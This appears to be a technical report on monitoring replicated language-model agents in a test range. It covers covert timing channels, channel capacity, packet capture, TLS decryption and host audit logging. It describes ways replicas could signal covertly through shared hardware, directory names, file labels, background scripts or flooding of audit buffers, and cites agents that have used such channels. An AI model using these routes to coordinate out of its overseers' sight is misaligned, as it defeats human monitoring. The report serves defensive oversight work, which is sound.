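Programs can slow each other down even if they share no data. Jiang and Wang demonstrated this in *Sync+Sync* with fsync, a system call that makes a program wait until its file is safely on the disk. One program's fsync calls took significantly longer while another program was also calling fsync, and they used the difference to build a covert channel.

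A log of system calls would include the fsync calls, but it may not show contention for processors, memory and processor caches, the small fast memories that hold recently used data. A program can send a 1 by running a loop that uses memory heavily and a 0 by pausing. The receiver repeats a fixed piece of work and measures how long it takes. Programs don't need system calls to use memory they already have or, on most current machines, to read the clock. Processors carry out billions of these small steps per second, so recording each one is infeasible.

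The kernel can record when it gives a processor to each program, but the record would show two busy programs, which is normal in a range full of agents. A developer makes the same point about an early timing channel on Multicians, a website about the Multics operating system. The sender only looked at data it had permission to use, and the receiver only looked at its own pages and read the clock. Gligor concludes that auditing is impractical for some channels of this type, including contention for the connection between processors and memory.

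The designer can then either separate the replicas so that they no longer share the hardware, or accept the channel and estimate the most information that could pass through it. Lampson had already suggested limiting the capacity of such channels as an easier alternative to closing them.

Putting each replica on its own physical host would separate them most thoroughly. In the illustrative range, 180 of the 380 ordered pairs of replicas share a host, and only these pairs compete directly for processors and memory. The operators could eliminate these pairs by using 20 hosts, but this would cost much more. Giving each virtual machine its own processor cores is cheaper, but machines on the same host would usually still share some cache, the path to memory and the disk.

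The replicas would share the repository's response time even on separate hosts. The repository could hold every reply until exactly two seconds after the request. This would hide the delays unless the real work took longer than two seconds, which a replica might be able to cause by overloading the service.

According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Lipner thought in 1975 that closing timing channels would slow systems unreasonably, but that storage channels could be closed with little overhead. Gligor reports a partial measure called fuzzy time, which makes the clocks that programs can see slightly random. This reduces the capacity of timing channels without eliminating them, and it slowed one system by only 5–6%.

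### Estimating a channel's capacity

The capacity of a channel is the highest rate, in bits per second, at which it can carry information without errors. If *N*(*t*) is the number of different messages that a sender could transmit in *t* seconds, the capacity is the value that log₂ *N*(*t*) / *t* approaches as *t* becomes very large.

In a simple case, a 0 takes *a* seconds to send and a 1 takes *b* seconds. Every message starts with one or the other, so the number of messages that take *t* seconds is *N*(*t*) = *N*(*t* − *a*) + *N*(*t* − *b*). The capacity is log₂ *x* bits per second, where *x* is the positive number for which *x*⁻ᵃ + *x*⁻ᵇ = 1. If a 0 takes one second and a 1 takes two, *x* is about 1.618 and the capacity is about 0.69 bits per second. An equal mix of 0s and 1s would give slightly less, about 0.67, because a good code uses the faster symbol more often.

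Kemmerer calculates a worst-case transmission rate for two programs that take turns on one processor. He assumes that a switch between them takes one millisecond and that both can measure time to a microsecond. The sender transmits *n* bits at a time by using the processor for up to 2ⁿ microseconds, which gives a rate of *n* / (0.001 + 2ⁿ × 0.000001) bits per second. Longer groups need fewer switches per bit but take exponentially longer to send, so the rate peaks at 6,369 bits per second with groups of 8 bits and falls to 2,354 with groups of 12. These figures are upper bounds because other programs would disturb the measurements and a real sender would have to correct the errors.

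### Does the one-bit-in-ten-seconds rule suit language-model agents?

The best-known threshold for auditing covert channels comes from the US Defense Department's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria of 1985. Its section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* calls a capacity above 100 bits per second high and one below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings. It recommends that, wherever possible, a system should be able to audit the use of any channel that may exceed one bit in ten seconds.

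These numbers had little theoretical basis. The guideline used 100 bits per second because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. Millen comments that few such terminals remained when he wrote, and that hardware channels carrying thousands of bits per second are nearly unavoidable. He also notes that a system's most valuable secret might be a 512-bit encryption key, which a channel of one bit per second could leak in less than nine minutes.

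Gligor thinks the threshold should depend on what the system contains. A channel of 10,000 bits per second might be tolerable in a system with 10,000 large satellite images, because it could leak only about 18 of them in an hour. But a channel of 0.1 bits per second could leak a 64-bit key in under 11 minutes. If the keys are used for eight hours, he suggests a limit of about 0.002 bits per second.

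For language-model agents, the answer depends on what they might want to send. At one bit in ten seconds, some examples would take the following times:

| Message | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A choice from a list of 16 approaches that both replicas already have | 4 bits | 40 seconds |
| A 12-character password, at 8 bits per character | 96 bits | 16 minutes |
| "The grader only checks the file name", at 8 bits per character | 288 bits | 48 minutes |
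| One gigabyte of model weights | 8 billion bits | About 2,500 years |

The sentence about the grader would take 30 minutes to send with a 5-bit code, which can encode lower-case letters and a space. Over the 72-hour illustrative run, a channel at the threshold could carry 25,920 bits, or about 540 English words at 8 bits per character and six characters per word. The message board at OpenAI started with a request for help that was a few words long.

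The threshold is therefore far too high for a range meant to show coordination. A password or one useful hint could change what another replica does for the rest of the run. The threshold would be adequate if the only concern were a replica sending out a copy of its model. An agent can also write a script that sends the bits over several hours, so it does not need a separate tool call for each one.

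Replicas may also need fewer bits to communicate than two unrelated programs would, because they are copies of one model. If both are likely to generate the same 16 approaches in the same order, one can identify an approach to the other with four bits, without sending the list. This makes short messages more worrying than their size suggests, although how often it would work in practice is an open question.

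A better starting point is the total amount of data that a pair of replicas could exchange during the run. If the designer wants to rule out the transfer of even one 96-bit password in 72 hours, the unrecorded channels between the pair must have a combined capacity below one bit per 45 minutes. Proving this would be hard for two virtual machines that share a processor. Operators who cannot afford separate hosts can still study such replicas, but they should not claim that a pair on the same host had no contact merely because the logs are empty.

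Designers have little reason to use a threshold for rows that a service can log. One directory name can contain an entire instruction, so the service should record every change and observation, however rare.

### How complete is the list?

Kemmerer acknowledges that the matrix can increase a designer's confidence that the list is complete but cannot prove it. He warns that an English description or a formal specification cannot reveal every channel, so he recommends repeating the analysis on the actual code.

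Manuals can leave out many of the operations that belong in the matrix. Gligor compared a matrix based on manuals, covering three internal variables of Xenix, a version of Unix, with an automatic analysis of the source code of Secure Xenix. The matrix missed about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another, and more than half of its entries lacked an R or an M. A range designer who uses a commercial repository may have only the manual, so it is sensible to test each cell on the running system as well.

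The method also assumes that only one program runs at a time and that each operation finishes before the next begins. In a range, 20 replicas may send requests at once. For example, if two uploads to the same path overlap, the result may depend on which one the repository finishes first. A matrix based on single operations would not include this dependence on timing.

Noninterference analysis can cover some of these weaknesses. It tests whether one user's actions can affect anything that another user sees. Replica 4 does not interfere with replica 17 if, for every sequence of requests that ends with one from replica 17, removing all of replica 4's requests would leave the final reply unchanged. This is a much stronger result than an empty row in a matrix, because it covers every sequence of requests. But the analysis requires a formal specification or source code, and Gligor considers manual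 analysis of a large system impractical. It would also be of little use for the repository, where replicas are supposed to be able to affect what others see. It suits the hypervisor better, since the aim there is to keep virtual machines apart. Haigh, Kemmerer and colleagues (1987) applied both noninterference analysis and the matrix method to the design of a real system, the Honeywell Secure Ada Target, to compare their strengths and weaknesses.

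Kemmerer and Porras (1991), in *Covert flow trees*, start from a single attribute and use a tree to search for sequences of operations that pass information through that attribute to a program that can detect it. The matrix would show that downloads can affect free disk space and that uploads depend on it. A tree would list the steps by which one replica could use free disk space to signal to another, and the designer could then test them. These methods are still taught. UC Davis' *Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026) lists noninterference, the matrix, information flow analysis and covert flow trees as ways to detect covert channels.

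A matrix describes the system only as it was when the designer made it. Kemmerer advises updating it whenever the system changes, presumably meaning changes by the developers, but in a range the agents can change the system too. An agent that becomes an administrator of the repository can delete files, replace them and edit settings, so the matrix needs new columns, and it may need new rows for the settings and any add-ons. A replica might also start a web server on its own virtual machine. If other replicas can connect to it, the range has a new shared service that no one has listed and that keeps no log.

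The operators therefore need to detect such changes during the run. They could set alerts for new administrator accounts, newly installed add-ons and programs that start accepting network connections. After an alert, they could treat the affected part of the matrix as out of date until somebody has checked it. If they find a change only after the run, they should mark the record as incomplete from the time of the change.

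## What does full packet capture record, and what does it miss?

Machines on a network exchange data in packets, which are usually no larger than about 1,500 bytes. Each packet has a header with the sender's and receiver's addresses, followed by a piece of the content. Full packet capture stores both parts of every packet with a timestamp. It doesn't depend on the agent framework or the services' log settings, so it can supply evidence that the framework and the service logs lack. The operators first have to decide where to copy the packets.

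### Taps, mirror ports and virtual switches

Cisco's *How to Capture Traffic* names two methods for physical networks, taps and mirror ports. A tap is a device in the cable that passes the traffic on and sends a copy to a recorder. On an optical cable, it can be a splitter that diverts part of the light. A mirror port is a port on the network switch that sends the recorder a copy of another port's traffic. Mirroring needs no new hardware, but the copies have to queue for the mirror port.

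Zhang and Moore (2007), in *Traffic Trace Artifacts due to Monitoring Via Port Mirroring*, recorded the same 1 Gbit/s link through a tap and a mirror port, then searched the mirrored copy for each packet in the tap's copy. At 60–70% load, they found every packet. At 130–140% load, which is possible because the link carries 1 Gbit/s in each direction, about 27% of the full-size packets were missing. This is roughly the expected loss when a port that can send 1,000 Mbit/s receives about 1,360 Mbit/s. Faster equipment has the same problem. FABRIC, an international research network, warns users that a 100 Gbit/s port can produce 200 Gbit/s of traffic, too much for a mirror port of the same speed.

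Even at moderate load, 17–21% of the full-size packets in the mirrored copy were out of order, almost always because the switch had merged the two directions of traffic in the wrong sequence. Timing errors were mostly well under a millisecond, but they averaged about 2.4 milliseconds on one overloaded switch. Errors this small rarely matter when one replica uploads a file in hour 10 and another downloads it in hour 31. They would matter in a study of timing channels, and Zhang and Moore recommend a tap for any analysis that needs exact timing.

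Neither method captures traffic between virtual machines on one host, because that traffic crosses no physical link, according to Napatech's *Setting up VM to VM Traffic Monitoring*. Operators can instead copy it at the virtual switch. For example, Open vSwitch's *ovs-tcpdump* creates a mirror port inside the switch and runs the recording program tcpdump on it. Copying uses the host's processor time. According to Red Hat's *Port Mirroring*, a virtual machine with mirroring switched on also uses more memory.

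Another option is to record at each machine's virtual network card. In *Sniffing VM Traffic on Openstack with Openvswitch*, rendoaw (2017) prefers this for the cloud software OpenStack, where a separate component between the card and the switch filters traffic. If that component blocks replica 4's attempt to contact replica 9, a recorder at replica 4's card will capture the attempt, but a recorder at the switch will not.

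### What a recorder at the outer boundary misses

Organisations often monitor the link between their network and the internet. Papastergiou, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *XNET*, did this for a large university network. In the illustrative range, the equivalent is the link over which the repository fetches packages from the archive, assuming the archive is outside the two hosts. A recorder there would capture the repository's requests to the archive but none of the traffic between the replicas and the three services.

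A recorder on the cable between the two hosts would do better, but it would still miss much of the traffic. The repository and name server are on the first host and the database is on the second, so the cable carries the traffic for only 30 of the 60 combinations of replica and service. To show a complete exchange, the recorder needs both the writer's and the reader's traffic:

| Traffic on the cable | Routes, out of 1,140 |
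|---|---|
| Both the writer's and the reader's | 270 |
| Only one of the two | 600 |
| Neither | 270 |

For instance, if replica 4 left a package in the repository for replica 7, the whole exchange would happen inside the first host, and so would a direct connection between the two replicas.

Real experiments have similar patterns. *Patchwork* (Shyamkumar, Bang and colleagues, 2025) found that 66.5% of experiments on FABRIC, which has many sites, used only one site, so their traffic was unlikely to cross the links between sites.

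Recording at both virtual switches closes this gap. It also records some packets twice, such as those in replica 17's download from the repository, which pass through both switches. The analyst has to remove one copy of each, but can first compare the two copies' timestamps to check roughly whether the two hosts' clocks agree.

### One download in three kinds of record

Suppose replica 17 downloads a 60,000-byte package over an unencrypted connection. Full capture stores the request and about 42 packets of content, from which an analyst can rebuild the package.

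A flow record summarizes all the packets that one connection sends in one direction, giving the addresses, times, and numbers of packets and bytes. *G-NetMon* (2011) says that a record in NetFlow version 5, a common format, is 48 bytes. The download would therefore produce two records totaling 96 bytes, but they would look the same for any other package of that size. Progress' *KVM Open vSwitch Port Mirroring* describes how to produce such records from a virtual switch.

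Large networks often calculate flow records from a sample of packets. Papastergiou and colleagues report that sampling one packet in 1,000, or even fewer, is not uncommon. At one in 1,000, the 42 packets would have about a 4% chance of leaving any trace, so a range should calculate its flow records from every packet.

A protocol log contains more than a flow record and takes much less space than a full capture. Zeek, an open-source network monitor, reconstructs each connection from its packets and writes a line for each web request with its path, response code and size. In OpenAI's repository, where agents put messages in directory names and in made-up page addresses, a log of paths could have contained the messages. Flow records would have shown only that agents were using the repository. Zeek logs only the fields selected in its settings, though, and it normally leaves out the body of an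 upload.

The sizes in a protocol log can also be misleading. TCP, which most connections use, numbers every byte, so Zeek can calculate the size of a transfer without having seen the content. In *How to correctly understand missed_bytes?*, Nick posted a log entry for a transfer of about 1.96 GB with an equally large number of missed bytes.

| Record | Unencrypted download | Encrypted download, without the keys |
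|---|---|---|
| Full capture | Everything in the request and the reply | Addresses, times, sizes, usually the server's name, and unreadable content |
| Flow records | Addresses, times, numbers of packets and bytes | The same |
| Protocol log | Addresses, times, path, response code, size | Addresses, times, size, usually the server's name |

Operators can generate flow records and protocol logs from a full capture later, but they cannot reconstruct the full capture from them. This is a good reason to start with full capture, although it takes far more storage.

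### What encryption hides

Most web services now encrypt their connections with TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses. Each connection begins with a partly readable handshake in which the two ends agree on keys. Papastergiou and colleagues keep only the first 20 packets of some connections, because these usually contain the server's name and the encryption methods on offer, and later packets are of little use without the keys. A range owner who has the keys should keep every packet, because the package is in the later ones.

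The server's name adds little information in the illustrative range, because it is the same for every connection to the repository. An analyst could perhaps guess which package replica 17 downloaded if only one package matched the download's size. The analyst could not read a new directory name, which would add only a few dozen bytes to an encrypted request.

### Three ways to restore the content

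The operators can record encrypted requests by placing a proxy between the replicas and a service. The replica's program makes an encrypted connection to the proxy, which decrypts each request, records it and sends it on over a second connection. The replica's machine has to trust the proxy's certificate, the digital document a server uses to prove its identity. Some programs accept only one particular certificate and will refuse to connect, so a replica may fail at a task that would work without the proxy. The proxy also rebuilds each request, which can change unusual details, and the service receives every request from the proxy's address instead of the replica's. If the operators run the service themselves, they can put the proxy directly in front of it and use the service's own certificate, which avoids the problem of trust.

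**Logged session keys.** Programs can save the keys for each connection to a file, which an analyst later uses to decrypt the capture. *The SSLKEYLOGFILE Format for TLS* (Thomson, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) describes the usual format. Each line contains the type of secret, a 32-byte random number from the start of the handshake that identifies the connection, and the secret itself. The analyst may also need the recorded handshake, because the file does not name the encryption method. Logging keys leaves the traffic unchanged and takes less than a kilobyte per connection.

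It can be difficult to get the keys from the replicas' programs. Operators usually turn on key logging through a setting that a program reads when it starts, but a program that a replica writes or installs may ignore it. The server has the same secrets, so if the repository's software supports key logging, the operators can save the keys there, where the replicas can't access them, and decrypt connections from any client. This seems the best of the three methods for services the operators control.

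Key files are also dangerous because anyone who obtains one can decrypt the recorded connections and may be able to alter those still open. Thomson and colleagues therefore restrict the format to systems in which TLS protects only test data. A closed range meets that condition, but if replicas can reach the internet, key files from their machines could include secrets for connections to other people's servers.

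A recorder inside the virtual machine can copy data before it is encrypted, as a program passes it to the encryption library. AgentSight works this way. The recorder needs no certificate or keys, but the range would need 20 of them. They would miss data from programs that contain their own encryption code, and a replica with administrator rights might be able to stop them. They also record what a program tried to send, which may differ from what the repository received if the connection failed.

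### Where packets get lost

If the recorder drops a packet, the original still reaches its destination, so the sender doesn't resend it and the capture permanently lacks that packet.

Packets can be lost at several points. A mirror port can overflow before the copy reaches the recorder. On the recorder, packets wait in the network card's queue and then in a kernel buffer until the capture program reads them, and either can fill up. At very high speeds, the disk is often the limit. Linux holds written data in memory and saves it to disk in the background. Shyamkumar and colleagues found that when too much data was waiting, Linux paused the program writing it, and packets were lost during the pause.

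Published tests give an idea of the rates involved. *AMON* (2015) describes an older monitoring system, and Shyamkumar and colleagues tested tcpdump and a faster system with special network cards.

| Test | Packets | Rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Moore, mirror port | 1,500 bytes | 0.6–0.7 Gbit/s | None |
| Zhang and Moore, mirror port | 1,500 bytes | 1.3–1.4 Gbit/s | About 27% |
| *AMON* | 64 bytes | 10 Gbit/s | 18% |
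| Shyamkumar and colleagues, tcpdump | 1,500 bytes, cut to 64 | Up to about 8.5 Gbit/s | None |
| Shyamkumar and colleagues, special cards | 1,514 bytes, cut to 200 | 100 Gbit/s | 0.67% |
| Shyamkumar and colleagues, special cards | 128 bytes | 15 Gbit/s | 0.1% |

At a given bit rate, small packets are harder to record because there are more of them. At 15 Gbit/s, about 15 million 128-byte packets arrive per second, nearly twice the rate of 1,514-byte packets at 100 Gbit/s. The tests that cut large packets to 64 or 200 bytes make full capture look easier than it is, because full capture has to write whole packets to disk.

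A range of 20 replicas will probably have much less traffic on average. *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026) reports that two capture methods each processed a whole trace of 320,524 packets at nominal rates of up to 100 Mbit/s, or 5 Mbit/s for each of 20 replicas. But packets can still be lost when average traffic is low. In *High-Speed Generation of Periodic Traffic Patterns on P4TG* (2026), short bursts overwhelmed a receiving program while the one-second average was only 24 Gbit/s on a 100 Gbit/s link. Virtual machines on the same host can also produce large bursts, since no cable limits their speed.

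Limiting the speed of each replica's virtual network card would reduce this risk. At 200 Mbit/s in each direction, the 20 replicas together could produce at most 8 Gbit/s. The operators should test their own recorder at that rate with complete packets.

Small losses can damage many records. If a recorder lost 1% of packets at random, about a third of 42-packet downloads would have at least one gap. Actual losses tend to be clustered. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026) describes one-way transfers with unexplained losses of between one and 109 packets, close together. Clustering leaves gaps in fewer downloads, but a small download could be missing entirely. Encryption makes gaps worse because TLS protects data in blocks of up to 16 kilobytes and checks each block as a whole, so one missing packet can make more than a quarter of the 60,000-byte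 package unreadable.

### How to count lost packets

Many capture programs report how many packets they dropped. Active Countermeasures' *Packet Loss, or “Why Is My Sniffer Dropping Packets?”* explains that this number includes only packets that reached the kernel but that the program didn't read in time. Operators need the counters on the network card and the switch to measure losses before the kernel.

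Zeek can also estimate loss from the traffic itself. In TCP, the receiver acknowledges the data it gets. If Zeek finds an acknowledgement for data it has not seen, the recorder must have missed something. Zeek's documentation says it reports the percentage of such acknowledgements every 15 minutes by default. In *Regarding bro capture_loss*, which uses Zeek's former name, another user replies to Maji that the figure is like a car's "Check engine" light, because it shows there is a problem but not where.

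This estimate does not cover name lookups, which mostly use a protocol without acknowledgements. It also misses connections that are entirely absent from the capture. The default warning level of 10% is much too high for a range, because random loss at that rate would leave a gap in almost every 42-packet download. Operators should set it far lower and keep the loss reports with the capture, so that an analyst who finds no exchange in a given hour can tell whether the recorder was working properly.

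### What remains outside the capture

Even when it works as designed, a complete and fully decrypted packet capture cannot record some kinds of state or event.

Full packet capture does not record activity inside a single machine. After replica 17 has downloaded the package, the capture cannot show whether any program opened it. If replica 4 copies a program to replica 9's machine, the capture records the transfer but may not show whether the program started. It also misses data that programs on the same virtual machine exchange without using its network card, and data that containers exchange through a shared storage volume.

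Agents can also encrypt content themselves. If a replica encrypts a file before uploading it, the file remains encrypted after the analyst removes the TLS encryption. The capture still shows the file's name and size, who uploaded it and who downloaded it, so the write–read pair lacks only the readable content, which the transcript or host records may contain. SSH, a common way to control another machine remotely, causes a similar problem because it does not use TLS, so the key files cannot decrypt its traffic.

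Finally, the capture does not show what happens inside a service after a request arrives. It can supply the text of a new property, which is missing from the repository's log, because that text is part of the request. But the repository might later delete the property in a routine clean-up, or send replica 17 an old listing without it. An add-on inside the repository, like those that OpenAI's agents installed, could change stored items without any new request. The capture shows how long each reply took, but not which replica's activity slowed it down.

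## What do host audit logs and process and file tracing record, and what do they miss?

A packet capture can show that replica 17 downloaded a package. To learn whether any program then opened it, an analyst needs records from replica 17's machine. Linux offers several ways to make these records, nearly all of which log a program's requests to the kernel. The methods differ in how much of each request they keep and in how they handle requests that arrive too fast to store.

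### One file write, from system call to stored record

The illustrative range has no shared volume, so suppose the operators build a second version of it. In this version, replicas 1 to 10 run in containers on the first host and share one directory, which replica 4 sees as `/shared`. Replica 4 saves the sentence "The grader only checks the file name" there, in a file called `notes.txt`. Its program makes three system calls:

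1. `openat` gives the kernel the file's name and asks to create the file for writing. The kernel checks permissions and returns a file descriptor, a small number such as 3 that stands for the open file.
2. `write` gives the kernel the number 3, the memory address of the text and the text's length, which is 36 bytes.
3. `close` tells the kernel that the program has finished with number 3.

The file's name appears only in the first call, and the text can be captured only during the second. An analyst who wants both has to match the two calls by their file descriptor.

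The Linux audit system is part of the kernel and records only what its rules select. A rule can list system calls or watch a file or directory. A watch for writing records when a program opens a file for writing but does not record the `write` calls that follow, because programs make so many of them. If a rule matches a call to `openat`, which opens a file, the kernel creates an event when the call finishes. The event contains the call's arguments and result, the process and its parent, the user, the program's path, the current directory, and the name and inode number of each file involved. (An inode is the file system's internal entry for a file.) The kernel queues the event, and a background program called auditd writes it to a log.

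If the operators have also selected `write`, a second event records the number 3, a memory address, the length and the result, but not the file's name or text.

An eBPF tracer runs programs in the kernel, which first verifies that they will finish and cannot corrupt its memory. *eAudit*, by Sekar, Kimm and Aich, describes a tracer that attaches such programs to the start and end of about 80 system calls. The programs read each call's arguments at the start and its result at the end. They collect records in a small buffer for each processor core. When a batch is full, they move it to a larger shared buffer, and a logging program writes the records from there to disk.

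| Field | Linux audit | eAudit |
|---|---|---|
| Time | To the millisecond, with a serial number | To the nanosecond |
| Process | Process, parent, user and program path | Process, with its parent in an earlier record |
| File | Name as the program gave it, current directory, inode number | Name as the program gave it |
| Result of the call | Yes | Yes |
| Text written | No | No |
| Average size of a record | 850 bytes | 17 bytes |

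The inode number is useful in a range with containers because the same file can have a different name in each container. If replica 9 has the shared directory mounted at `/data`, its log entry for reading the note will give the path as `/data/notes.txt`. The inode number and the storage device number together show that this is the file replica 4 wrote. With eAudit's records, an analyst would also need to know where each container mounted the directory.

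Some tracers keep part of the text. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023) report in *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* that the widely used tracer Sysdig shortens long values, such as the content of a read, to 80 bytes, which would be enough for Replica 4's 36-byte note. But Sekar and colleagues report that Sysdig's records left out the data in their tests, so operators should check what their own configuration keeps.

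Host records also show which program started which. In the OpenAI case, a background script posted a message after its agent's transcript had ended. Host records could have shown when the agent started the script and whether the script was still running.

The Windows security log can also record access to chosen files and folders, including the account, the program and the type of access, but not the contents. Sysmon, a free Microsoft tool, logs process starts, network connections and newly created files. Event Tracing for Windows records a wider range of kernel events, but Jiang and colleagues note that users must provide the program that collects them.

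### How the recording tools differ

Falco, Tracee and Tetragon are open-source security tools that use eBPF. The Linux interfaces inotify and fanotify let a program request notifications about file events. CamFlow is a research system for whole-system provenance capture. It records how information passes between processes, files and connections in a graph.

| Tool | Events it reports | Content it keeps | Identifies the container? |
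|---|---|---|---|
| Linux audit | System calls and file access that its rules select | Arguments and file names | No |
| Falco | Events that match a detection rule | Fields that the rule names | Yes |
| Tracee | System calls, security checks, kernel and network events | Arguments, and copies of written files if the operators ask for them | Yes |
| Tetragon | Process starts and exits, and whatever else a policy selects | Arguments that the policy names | Yes |
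| inotify | Opens, reads, changes and deletions in watched directories | File names | No, and it doesn't identify the process |
| fanotify | Similar events, across a whole file system if necessary | Process number, and access to the file itself | Only through the process number |
| CamFlow | Flows between processes, files and connections | The objects involved and how they are related | No |

The security tools need new rules before they are useful in a range. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of Linux's 407 system calls, Falco's attack signatures refer to 41 and Tracee's to 19. A tool that looks only for attacks would probably miss a note in a shared folder, because leaving one is not an attack.

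File notification is easy to add for a shared directory. A program on the host could use fanotify to copy each file as soon as a replica closes it after writing, which would supply the text that audit events lack. But if another replica overwrote the file before the program read it, the copy would contain the newer text. Both interfaces have queues of limited length. When one overflows, the program receives a warning but not the missing events.

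CamFlow comes closest in principle to what a range needs, because its graph directly shows information passing from one process to a file and from that file to another process. But it is hard to use because it requires a modified kernel and, according to Houssel and colleagues, is no longer maintained.

### Where in the kernel to record

A tracer can attach to system calls or to the points where the kernel checks whether its security policies allow an operation. The Linux framework for these checks is called Linux Security Modules. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) describes eBPF programs that use these points for auditing and enforcing policy.

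Houssel and colleagues prefer to attach tracers to the security checks, because the kernel has made its own copy of the file name by then. A tracer attached to the start of a system call often has to read the name from the program's own memory. The program may change the name before the kernel uses it, which would leave the wrong name in the log. In Linux 6.14, 69% of system calls take at least one value that the program could change in this way.

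Recording at the security checks can also use less processor time. In one test, a program in a container created 50,000 files of 512 KB each. Recording each creation and its outcome with a program attached to the security check increased processor time by 7.3%. The fastest alternative at the same place needed a second attachment to learn the outcome, and increased it by 10%. For network connections and process starts, all the methods added only about 1–2%.

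The recommended setup records only operations that every security policy has allowed. This suits Houssel and colleagues, who want a graph of what actually happened, but a range also needs a record of failed requests. A request for a missing file may fail before the kernel reaches the check that the tracer is watching. Operators should therefore also record the results of system calls, including failures.

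The choice of hooks may depend on which ones the kernel supports. Sekar and colleagues used only system-call hooks because some Linux distributions, including Ubuntu, required a rebuilt kernel to run eBPF programs at the security checks. Range operators usually choose their own kernel, so needing to rebuild it is less of an obstacle for them than for a company with thousands of existing servers.

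### When one process crowds out the others' records

The kernel writes events to a buffer, and a separate program collects them. If the collector is too slow, the buffer fills. The recording system can then drop events or make the monitored programs wait.

Jiang and colleagues studied what they call the super producer threat, in which one process makes so many system calls that the records of other processes are lost. The process needs no administrator rights. The Linux audit system and the tracers Sysdig and LTTng are all vulnerable because each uses a single thread to collect events from the whole machine.

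Jiang and colleagues measured the effect by running one process per processor core, each calling `write` repeatedly for 30 seconds. Sysdig lost 31% of the events on a virtual machine with one core and 98.5% on one with 32 cores, because a single thread was still collecting the events from all 32 processes. The Linux audit system lost nearly all events even when the processes ran at 1% of their top speed.

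They then tried a more realistic case, with two web applications on one server. Simulated visitors kept the first application busy while the researchers broke into the second. In 120 attempts, the Linux audit system and Sysdig never recorded the break-in, and LTTng missed it 107 times. Limiting each application's share of the processor barely helped. Sysdig still missed 115 of the 120 break-ins, because the busy application could fill the buffer without exceeding its limit.

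A replica could easily cause the same problem by accident. In *No Provenance Left Behind*, Mao, Ujcich and Ma (2025) overloaded Sysdig with five threads scanning a system directory. Agents often search directories and compile software. In the container version of the range, a burst of this activity by replica 4 could erase the records of the nine other replicas on its host. With virtual machines, each kernel has its own buffer and collector, so replica 4 would mostly crowd out its own records.

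### Why studies of the same tools disagree

Published loss figures for one tool can range from nothing to nearly everything:

| Test | Tool | Events lost |
|---|---|---|
| Sekar and colleagues, simulated mail server, one thread | Linux audit | None |
| | CamFlow | About 66% |
| Jiang and colleagues, repeated writes, 32-core virtual machine | Linux audit | Nearly all |
| | Sysdig | 98.5% |
| | LTTng | 71.9% |
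| Houssel and colleagues, 50,000 new files | CamFlow | 96% |
| | eAudit | None |
| Houssel and colleagues, files, connections and process starts | SPADE, which uses the Linux audit log | 91–99% |

Differences in settings and workloads probably explain most of the apparent contradiction between the results for the Linux audit system. When the audit queue is full, the kernel can make a program wait for space, and it drops the event if none appears within a set time. Sekar and colleagues tried all the settings that affect performance and ran one single-threaded program at a time. The audit system lost no events, but it slowed the simulated mail server by a factor of about eight. Jiang and colleagues kept every core busy, and Houssel and colleagues left each tool on its default settings. Some of the loss in the last row may also have happened in SPADE, a provenance system, after the events had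 left the audit system.

For a range, waiting is usually better than losing records, but an eightfold slowdown could make replicas run out of time on their tasks. It could also change their behaviour, for example by making them give up on a command that seems to have stalled.

### Ways to lose fewer events

Larger buffers only delay the loss of events if events keep arriving too fast. Jiang and colleagues increased the buffers to the largest size that did not crash the system. On 32 cores, Sysdig still lost 86–88% of events, LTTng about half and the Linux audit system over 99%.

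eAudit reduces the work for each event. Its records are small, and it moves them to the shared buffer in batches. Without batches, Sekar and colleagues saw losses of up to 60% on a 12-core machine. With at least 18 system calls in each batch, they saw none in any of their tests. The default is 100, which leaves a comfortable margin but keeps records in memory for longer before they reach the disk.

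Houssel and colleagues tested eAudit independently and also found no losses. It used 5.9% more processor time for network connections and 12% more for files. These results make it the strongest candidate among the systems they measured, although it does not identify containers and nobody maintains it. Mao and colleagues say it could still overflow if the collector gets too little processor time.

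Jiang and colleagues' system, NoDrop, instead gives each thread its own buffer. When the buffer fills, the thread must stop and process its own records before continuing, so a busy process slows itself down instead of crowding out the others. NoDrop lost no events in any test and increased the applications' running time by 6.6% on average. But Mao and colleagues report that it can crash mainstream kernels and depends on a memory-protection feature of Intel processors. Jiang and colleagues had argued that other processors have similar features.

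Mao and colleagues instead changed the scheduler, the part of the kernel that decides which program runs next. Their scheduler, Venus, uses a small neural network to give the collector enough processor time and to hold back processes that produce too many events. They observed no losses in settings where other schedulers lost 39–98% of events, but they do not guarantee that Venus will prevent all losses.

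How much recording slows a machine also depends on the machine's size. Sysdig increased the time that the web server Nginx needed per request by 55% on a one-core virtual machine and by 5.5% on 32 cores, where the collector could use a spare core. Twenty small virtual machines may therefore lose fewer records than one large container host, but each would slow down more.

These tests are deliberately harsh, and agents spend much of their time waiting for a model to reply. Two eBPF tools designed for agents slowed typical coding tasks only slightly. Zheng and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 2.9% for AgentSight, and Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured at most 8% in *AgentLoupe*. A recorder with low average overhead can still lose events during a short burst, so the operators should keep each recorder's count of dropped events with its log, as they would for packet capture.

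### Reads and other calls that no rule selects

Even a recorder that never drops an event can miss activity, often because its rules don't cover it. An audit watch for changes to `/shared` would record replica 4 creating the note but not replica 9 reading it. Adding reads to the watch fixes this but makes the log much larger.

Other omissions are harder to notice. Sekar and colleagues chose their system calls for investigating attacks, and their list includes every call recorded by the earlier system they consider most comprehensive. It covers creating a directory but omits the calls for listing a directory, checking whether a file exists, locking a file and attaching a text label to a file. OpenAI's agents sent messages through directory names and labels. If this tracer monitored a shared volume, its log would contain the name of each new directory. When another replica listed those names,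 the log would show that the replica had opened the parent directory, but not what it saw there. The log would not contain the text of any label.

The operators can fill these gaps within the host layer by recording the missing calls, and the shared resource matrix is a good guide to which calls to add. If the log has every creation, renaming and deletion since the start of the run, an analyst can also work out which names a listing would have returned.

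### Writes through mapped memory

A program can ask the kernel to map a file into its memory. It can then read and change the file through that memory, without a system call for each access. The host log records that the program opened and mapped the file, but not what it changed or when. inotify and fanotify do not report these changes either.

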